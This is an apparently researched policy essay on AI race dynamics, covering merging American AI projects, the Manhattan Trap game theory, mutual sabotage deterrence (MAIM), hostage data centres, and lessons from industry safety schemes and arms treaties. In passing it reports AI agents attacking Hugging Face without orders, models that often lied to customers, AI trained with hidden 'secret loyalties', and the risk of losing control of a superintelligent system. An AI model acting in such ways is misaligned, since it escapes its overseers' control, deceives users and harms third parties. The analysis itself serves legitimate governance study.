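Merging the American companies would remove the leader's closest rivals from the race, which makes the leader safer in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of the next American company and seven months ahead of China. If each month of lead counts for 0.05 in the model and enmity between American companies is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. After a merger, the closest rival is Chinese, and the safety level rises to 0.35 even if enmity with China is twice as high, at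 1. If the American lead over China then shrinks to two months, the safety level falls back to 0.1.

The gain could be smaller for several reasons. Teams inside one project may still compete. Regulation could slow a race between American companies without merging them. Forethought also points out that rivals sometimes make each other safer, for instance by publishing safety research to look responsible or by finding faults in each other's systems.

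Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also posted their analysis, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, on the forum LessWrong, where readers disputed that last point. One commenter compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. If one dangerous system can cause a catastrophe, fewer draws are better. If each project carries an independent 5% risk, the total risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five.

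A defender of having several projects replied that a single success could also save everyone, because a laboratory that learned how to make AI safe could share the method or produce evidence of danger that nobody could ignore. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved the problem than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors, and later pointed out that customers had switched to more capable models even when those models often lied. By then the defender was more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he preferred two to six.

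Their disagreement depends on whether a careful developer can protect the world from a careless one. If so, each extra project adds a chance of success. Otherwise, each adds risk, though more slowly than in the urn if the projects use the same methods, because they would then share many of the same flaws.

Merging could also slow AI development overall. Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation as reasons a national project might fail to extend its lead over China. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar thought a large slowdown was the most important effect, and a good one if it left more time for safety research. When another reader asked whether government control had slowed the atomic bomb, the first replied that hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project could only speed up the work. A national AI project would take over a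 field that is already moving quickly.

### Security and secrecy

Advocates of a national project often argue that companies cannot protect their work from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such a programme, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, and the public version of the study is redacted.

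A thief needs to succeed against only one of several companies with similar models. In the discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's post, a commenter gave the example of a spy agency with a 50% chance of robbing a single national project. If the agency had to divide its effort among three companies and had a 33% chance against each, it would have a 70% chance of robbing at least one. Making theft harder protects the leader's lead and keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists and smaller states.

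But a national project might attract more determined attacks, and sooner. It might be larger than the companies it replaced. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people a spy could recruit, while a project that hired 1,000 in order to beat China would have more than three times as many. Advocates of keeping several projects expected the government to be able to give between two and five separate developers the second-highest of RAND's five levels of security, and perhaps the highest, in which case security is not a reason to merge them.

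Secrecy has also worked badly as a defence in the past. Soviet spies passed designs for the American plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Secrecy did keep information from politicians who should have supervised the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman learned its full details only in April 1945, after he had become president.

Scientists in a classified programme also have fewer ways to raise an alarm. A company employee can leave, publish a warning and join a competitor, but someone on a secret national project might commit a crime by describing their concerns, and would have no competitor to join.

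### Customers, courts and checks on power

Forces that normally make products safer, such as customer pressure and lawsuits, work poorly on AI companies and would hardly affect a government project. Its main customer would be the government itself, and courts could hold it liable only as far as the government had agreed to be sued.

People harmed by a national programme may have little legal recourse, as American nuclear testing shows. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent over radioactive fallout from tests in Nevada and awarded damages in ten cancer cases. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987, because American law does not let people sue the government over its officials' policy judgments. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, decades after most of the exposure.

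Regulation is also weaker when a government supervises itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to split the agency. A state that builds AI would have the same conflict of interest, so it would be less useful as an outside enforcer at home.

A government project doesn't need to release a product to pay investors, so it can delay deployment without going bankrupt. It may also give more weight than a company would to harm to the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct US government control and proposes seven features that would make it less dangerous. Officials would have to build such safeguards in from the beginning, since no competitor or customer would demand them later.

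Forethought worries most about concentrated power. If one project has the only advanced AI in the West, outsiders have no comparable system to check it with. The project's leaders might train the AI to have "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve a small group, and fewer independent experts could notice. The project would also work closely with the president, who already controls the armed forces, so fewer people would need to cooperate for a coup to succeed.

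A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, for example by doing only pre-training and safety tests, then letting many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. However, officials could withdraw such arrangements once the project became powerful, whereas a competitor does not need anyone's permission to act as a check on it.

Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse than several. Its researchers say they are very uncertain, and their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would have more reason to accept concentrated power to end the race between American companies.

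### How a rival state would respond

If several American companies merged under government control, China would have a clear sign that the United States considered AGI decisive. Forethought expects that China would then speed up its own work and try harder to steal American models. An American project could also lead Beijing to start concentrating China's computing power.

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar asked why China would respond to who owned the laboratories rather than to what their systems could do. The reply was that pooling national resources would change China's view of the technology's importance. A company can chase AGI to impress investors, but a government that takes over an industry has to spend public money and political capital, which makes its belief in the technology more credible. The reader also noted that a project set up to make AI safe would send a different signal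 from one set up to beat China. The signal would differ only if Beijing believed the stated purpose, and secrecy would make that less likely.

A larger lead would give the United States more time to be careful in the final stages of development, but politics might prevent it from using that time. A government that has taken over an industry to win a race will struggle to explain why it is slowing down. A company would have less trouble explaining a delay, because it has not promised the country a victory.

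In the same discussion, someone who defended having several American projects rather than one thought the case for combining the American and Chinese efforts was probably stronger than the case for combining American companies, which Washington could regulate instead. He still thought a joint project between the two countries was very unlikely.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman set out to show in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a mistake even if its supporters are right about what superintelligence can do. They accept two assumptions that the case for racing needs, and derive three dangers from them:

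1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its power must grow too suddenly for others to catch up, and it must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival will therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and may go to war to stop it.
4. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Because its abilities must grow very quickly to give a decisive advantage, its developers would have little time to learn how to control it.
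5. The few people who controlled such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. A project meant to protect democracy could end it.

If these dangers are great enough, the race is a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid the danger of war, and reject them all. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centres and many researchers, which would be hard to hide. The rival might think it could win the race, but then the two sides would be so close that neither could spare time for safety. They see a similar problem with espionage, since the rival keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't.

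Katzke and Futerman use example payoffs to illustrate how much trust the two states would need. A state gets 10 if both hold back, 0 if it holds back alone, 2 if it races alone and 1 if both race. (Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and contradicts their explanation.) The trust threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11, meaning that a state does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is higher than that. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

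Their other numerical example leads to the opposite conclusion. A state close to building superintelligence thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that its rival will build the system if it abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. By the same logic, it would abstain only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival would also abstain. In general, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint is 1 minus the probability that its own project ends in disaster. The following table adds the other two dangers, with illustrative figures.

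| Risk of war | Risk of losing control | Risk of losing free government | Chance that racing ends in disaster | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 10% | 0% | 28% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 42% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 0.13 |

A very low threshold therefore requires very high risks. When the risks are moderate, the game is still a stag hunt, but the states need a lot of trust or reliable inspection.

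The people who decide may also give less weight to the third danger. A president or party leader who expected to control the system might not count concentrated power as a loss. In the third row, such a leader would ignore the 20% risk to free government and use the threshold of 0.72 instead of 0.58.

Some strategists reject the first assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, both the trap and the most urgent reason to race disappear. Countries might still compete for ordinary commercial and military advantages. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

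The second assumption seems to be the weaker one. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing from victory if its rival holds back, but some supporters of American leadership in AI want more than survival. Amodei has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the dominance they enjoyed after the Soviet collapse, and the Genesis order refers to global dominance. If a state values mutual restraint at 1, disaster at 0 and a safe victory at more than 1, it may race even when it knows its rival has stopped. At the 28% risk of disaster in the table's second row, racing becomes the better choice once victory is worth more than 1/0.72, or about 1.39. The Manhattan Project's history after November 1944 suggests that governments can develop such preferences.

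Leaders can also rank the outcomes as Katzke and Futerman expect. Their paper quotes Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, on the fear that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, his enmity was below 1 even towards Nazi Germany. He and his colleagues went ahead because their calculations showed that the atmosphere would not burn. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so a government in a hurry could more easily persuade itself that the risk was small.

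### Directing companies without owning them

A government can also direct private developers without taking them over. The Manhattan Project worked largely this way. The Army owned the plutonium plant at Hanford and set its goals. The chemical company DuPont supplied the engineers and built and ran the plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government protected the company against liability.

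The US government can already steer AI companies in many ways, such as offering contracts, classifying their work, restricting exports or using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of others. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's work expected that informal pressure would often be enough, since officials could ask to take part in important decisions and hint at harsher measures if a company refused. He thought the government would take control of the most advanced AI before it transformed the economy, but would not merge the companies, because a merger would slow them down.

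This arrangement has some clear safety advantages. The government could hold all its companies to the same minimum standard, or require approval before anyone trained a much more capable model, as Forethought suggests. The companies would remain separate centres of power, and customers could still sue them. A government with that authority could also promise a foreign state to keep to a common pace. Some commenters said such close control amounts to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar's side answered that several regulated companies are still very different from one project with sole control of the technology.

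However, a government may use its influence to remove restrictions instead of adding them. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was essential to national security and that Anthropic was a danger to national security.

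Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in force while it considered the case.

The dispute was about how the military may use a model rather than how carefully a company tests one, but the same pressure could work against a safety standard. A company that is alone in refusing a government's terms risks losing the contract to a rival. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, although it said the agreement contained similar limits. If every leading developer had insisted on the same terms from the start, the department would have had no comparable supplier to turn to.

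A company independent enough to refuse the state can act as a check on it, which a national laboratory could not easily do. Anthropic was also able to challenge the government in court. A government department would normally have had to obey or see its director replaced.

Private ownership makes it harder for other countries to know what a state is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary AI and not yet part of the economy. They admit that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since soldiers and civilians use the same systems. State-directed companies fall somewhere between these two cases. A company might use its data centres to train an experimental military system one week and to answer customers' questions the next, and its government could deny having a national programme.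 Inspectors could more easily identify a single official project, though the government running it might be less willing to let them in.

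## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that fears a rival's AI project and can't inspect it may try to disable it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could keep states from racing to superintelligence. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

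In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to see a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. They think the most likely route to a decisive lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and a lead of a few months grows too large to close. A recursion could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

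For now, a determined state could probably disrupt a rival's AI project. Leading developers need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, their chip supply is fragile, and most have lax security. If each government expects its rivals to wreck any project that comes close to success, it has less reason to start one.

### From spying to air strikes

Sabotage could begin well short of war. A state would first spy on the project to learn how far it had got. It might then secretly degrade the training of a model, attack the developer's computers openly, and finally damage data centres or their power supply by force. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that a minor attack is not mistaken for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities.

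International law does not clearly forbid peacetime spying, but the United Nations Charter bans force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description belongs to the bid for total dominance, and that disrupting such a bid is self-defence. Their reply works only if the attacker can tell a bid for dominance from an ambitious commercial project.

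In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney ask whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both. They expect states to consider sabotage whatever anyone advises, and they want clear warnings and inspection to make it less chaotic. If their prediction is right, many of the dangers that critics attribute to MAIM would exist in any race for superintelligence. But if governments would otherwise have left each other's projects alone, encouraging them to prepare attacks creates a new danger.

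### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. Arnold (2025) draws the same distinction in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this distinction and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of an AI project |
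|---|---|---|
| What a state must detect | A nuclear attack | The type of research inside a data centre |
| What crosses the line | Use of nuclear weapons | Fully automated AI research, or an earlier step towards it |
| What the response must achieve | Unbearable damage to the attacker | A long enough delay |
| Why the rival may doubt the threat | Retaliating would not undo the first attack | It may mean attacking a nuclear power that has not attacked anyone |

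Arnold's main concern is that states can't see enough of each other's research, so a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the same would be true without MAIM, and that a state with a credible threat has leverage to demand more openness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so faster development might improve stability. If she is right, a standoff meant to delay superintelligence for several years could prolong the most dangerous period, unless openness improved in the meantime.

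Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at recursion, when a large fleet of AI systems is engineering its successors unaided. They add that the line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI could take over research gradually. AI systems already help to build their successors, and an outsider would struggle to tell when they had begun to do so unaided.

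The line may also be set too late. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would leave more time but cover more ordinary research, so a government would have to threaten violence over work that might never become dangerous.

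Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters a state whoever is responsible. This is true of the damage itself, but they also want states to use small attacks to signal growing alarm. If a training run fails for no apparent reason, the developer may miss the warning and blame its own engineers, or it may blame the wrong country. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank IAPS, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it has no other way to compete. If the United States blamed China for a Russian attack, it might retaliate against a country that had refrained from sabotage.

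### Whether the threat would work

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found all the new American data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying. Easier access should also make sabotage short of bombing easier. But governments want to prevent theft, and the defences against it would also keep saboteurs out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack, MAIM would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore ask states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This request is awkward for a government that has just learned how exposed its laboratories are, and it reflects a version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its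 rivals feel less safe.

Developers can also spread their computing across sites and countries. If a developer has copied a finished model to several sites, an attack on one of them destroys machines but not the model. Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia, so a strike on their training might have to hit a third country. Large training runs still need many chips working together, so training a model is easier to disrupt than using it afterward.

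Attacks on nuclear programmes have tended to delay them rather than end them. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran replaced. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only for a delay of some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, but a delay that drives the work into secrecy makes verification harder.

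Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a believable threat would deter a determined state, because the state would be about as badly off giving up its project as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods. Rehman and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the state's ordinary AI industry, which it could keep if it gave up superintelligence but might lose in an attack. The threat therefore works better against states that value this industry more.

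The most severe threats on the escalation ladder are the least credible. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when others attacked their nuclear programmes. The same was true of the two Gulf states where Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in March 2026, in retaliation for an American and Israeli campaign. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran then published a list of dozens of targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. The attack shows that a state will bomb a data centre during a war, but not that it would start a war with a nuclear power to stop a training run.

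Some American analysts want their government to consider sabotaging a rival's AI project. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from a Washington think tank, featured a report called "Superpowers and AGI" in September. The report urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to build AGI first, including strikes before China had built it. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) says many critics called the idea reckless. Such proposals may make the threat more believable, but they also give China a reason to hide or protect its data centres early.

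The threat must also reach the people who make the decisions. The IAPS review observes that private companies make many of the important choices about AI in the United States, and expects the government to become more involved if China began sabotaging those companies. Such attacks could push the US government from supporting companies towards running a national programme, which would alarm China further.

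### What the threat does to the game

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 0, 9 and 3, suppose the rival will try to sabotage a state that races alone, and succeeds with probability m. If the sabotage succeeds, the racing state gets 1 because it has lost its project. The rival gets 4 because it has avoided defeat but must bear the cost of the attack and its consequences. On average, racing alone is then worth 9 − 8m, and holding back alone is worth 4m.

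False alarms reduce the value of mutual restraint. If both states hold back but each has a 20% chance of being attacked by mistake, which also leaves it with a payoff of 1, the expected payoff from mutual restraint falls from 8 to 6.6.

| Chance of stopping a lone racer (m) | Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Trust threshold, no false alarms | Trust threshold, 20% false alarms |
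|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | none, it always races | none, it always races |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1 | 0.67 | none, it always races |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without false alarms, a 25% chance of successful sabotage is enough to turn the game into a stag hunt, but false alarms can make the same threat fail. If m is the chance that a racing state is sabotaged and f is the chance that a state holding back is sabotaged by mistake, restraint can be worth more than racing alone only when m is above (1 + 7f)/8. When the two chances are equal, m would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Making the threat more violent doesn't help, because a state that expects an attack either way has nothing to gain from restraint. Arnold's objection about visibility therefore matters more than most of the others.

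A state may also attack before it knows whether its rival has crossed the line. A preemptive attack responds to an imminent threat, while a preventive attack responds to a more distant one. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as preemption and hope it will make preventive war less likely, but they concede that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

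Suppose a state believes there is a probability q that its rival is secretly racing. An attack now has a 75% chance of success, worth 4, and a 25% chance of failure, worth −4, so its expected value is 2. If the state waits and the rival is holding back, the state gets 8. If the rival is racing, the state can still attack next year with the same odds. Waiting is therefore worth 8(1 − q) + 2q, which is more than 2 unless the state is certain that its rival is racing.

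But if an attack next year would be hopeless because the rival will have protected its data centres, waiting is worth only 8(1 − q). The state then does better to attack now if it is more than 75% sure that the rival is racing. If it also expects a defeat to put it under the winner's permanent control, worth −7 instead of 0, it attacks whenever it is more than 40% sure. A state that expects to lose its chance to attack can therefore attack a rival that is probably not racing. Better security and fast progress in AI both shorten the time in which an attack could work.

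### Holding each other's data centres hostage

Fudenberg and Koh cite a second proposal in which threats to data centres sustain cooperation between the United States and China. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

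*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes his forecasting group's plan for a verified deal. The deal would prohibit rapid bursts of automated AI research and require frontier training centres to publish their architectures and training methods. To back up the deal, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's computing power if it is willing to lose its own.

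The plan is closer to nuclear deterrence than MAIM is, because the victim of an attack can strike back. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, it would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that deliberately vulnerable sites invite seizure, surprise attack or destruction in a false alarm. A government whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can wait and check whether an alarm is real, but a government that expects to lose the data centres it holds hostage may feel it has to destroy them first.

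Mutual destruction is also too drastic a response to small violations. A victim whose payoff would otherwise fall to 0 can credibly threaten to destroy both sides' computing power, since that would leave it with 1. But if a breach would only reduce the victim's payoff from 8 to 6, the rival can safely assume that the victim will put up with it. A series of such breaches could give the rival a decisive lead.

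A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators approve of it, but American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees. The critic doubts that either country would expose its economy to its main rival on those terms. Radar can confirm a missile launch, but an alarm about AI would come from experts who often disagree. A country that depended less on AI chips might even destroy both sides' computing power for an advantage unrelated to safety.

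One of the plan's creators replied that they had deliberately left the rules loose and would welcome a better procedure. He thought that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve the situation. Open research might help by reducing false alarms. But mutual vulnerability helps only if both governments expect to settle most disagreements without sabotage, so the plan needs a procedure for doing that from the start.

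### What companies can do to each other

A company that broke into a rival's data centre to stop its work would be committing a crime. It might well have the technical means, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to. Companies have to rely on milder sanctions:

- **Lawsuits** need a legal wrong, and cutting safety to move faster does not usually wrong a competitor. When xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, it alleged theft of trade secrets, not carelessness.
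- **Hiring** a rival's researchers is legal and can slow the rival down. But they usually continue the same work for their new employer, so this changes who is ahead more than how fast the industry moves.
- **Publicity** can cost a careless company customers and staff, if they can judge the accusation.
- **Appeals to regulators** can bring fines or orders to stop, but the government must be willing to act. It may also suspect that the complaint is meant to hurt a competitor.

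The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have none of these options. They can punish a rival for racing only by racing too, which exposes both to more danger. Sabotage could reduce that danger by setting the rival back, but it also risks war.

States can also recruit scientists, publish accusations and restrict trade, so force is an additional option for them, and the most severe one. It is faster than anything a company can do and needs nobody else's consent. A company accused of recklessness can show a judge its records and appeal if it loses, but a government planning an attack judges the accusation itself, often using secret intelligence that the accused never sees. No court can make the government rebuild a data centre it destroyed by mistake.

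## Industry safety schemes and arms treaties

A government that can check what its rivals are doing has less reason to sabotage them. Industries and states have tried for decades to build such checks, and some schemes have worked much better than others. Two American industries that promised to police themselves and two Cold War arms treaties show why.

### Nuclear plants and chemical factories

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. On the advice of a presidential panel, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to inspect and grade each plant.

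The companies accepted this because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also had less to gain than most businesses from cutting safety, since government regulation limited competition between them.

INPO has no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes, and some defied it in its first five years. But it can put a lot of pressure on them. According to slides from the think tank CSIS, a plant's rating affects its insurance premiums, and INPO can take a complaint to the company's board, which may replace executives or shut the plant. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the legal power to close a plant. It has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

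Rees's 1994 history of the scheme, *Hostages of Each Other*, credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which also became stricter after Three Mile Island. INPO and the NRC both missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers there found it in 2002.

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. In 1989 its main trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

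Responsible Care set no targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled nobody for falling short in the scheme's first decade, partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish each other.

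King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size and products.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference is not statistically significant when the analysis gives each company its own baseline. The study therefore does not firmly show that the programme made things worse. But it offers no evidence that the programme helped its members improve faster, even though the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox suspect that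 some companies used membership to hide poor performance, since outsiders could not easily tell which members were careful.

Later research is more mixed. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion paper on accidents, however, they found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction.

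The two results are compatible because an explosion damages the company's own plant, so managers welcome advice on preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A trade association can apparently spread methods that its members already want to use, but has trouble making them pay for other people's safety. AI companies might similarly learn from each other how to keep hackers out, but still refuse to slow down development.

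The chemical industry eventually moved closer to INPO's model. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

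### Germ weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but gives nobody the right to inspect them. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

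The lack of inspections also misled the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found that they had stopped making weapons years before.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. For 13 years, each country could also station inspectors outside a former missile factory in the other, where they weighed large vehicles as they left and X-rayed some of them.

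Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and years of talks did not resolve the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a missile that the treaty had banned. It left partly because China had never joined and was building such missiles.

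### What separated success from failure

| | Who checked | What a cheat had to fear | What a secret cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Industry inspectors and the NRC | Higher premiums, dismissed executives, closure | Lower costs |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Embarrassment among peers | Lower costs and a better reputation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | A complaint that the Soviet Union could veto | A weapon its rivals had given up |
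| INF Treaty | The other side's inspectors until 2001 | The other side rebuilding its missiles | A modest military advantage |

In both pairs, the scheme with outside checks did better. But checks alone were not enough, since the United States detected the Russian missile and still could not make Russia give it up. The NRC could have closed an offending plant and kept the rules in force for the others. Under the INF Treaty, the wronged party had to do the enforcing, and its strongest response was to end the treaty.

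Two states that sign an arms agreement usually check each other's compliance. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 ways of checking compliance with arms agreements. In 58 of the 61 that belong to two-party agreements, the parties inspect each other. Agreements with more members use international inspectors more often, though the parties still carry out the checks themselves in 53% of cases.

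The gain from cheating determines how good the checks must be. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 0, 9 and 3, suppose that a player who cheats has a probability q of being caught early enough for the other side to respond in kind, which leaves both with 3. Cheating is then worth 9 − 6q, so honesty pays once q is above 1/6. If successful cheating is worth c instead of 9, honesty pays when:

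q > (c − 8) / (c − 3)

| Value of cheating undetected (c) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 17% |
| 12 | 44% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 100 | 95% |

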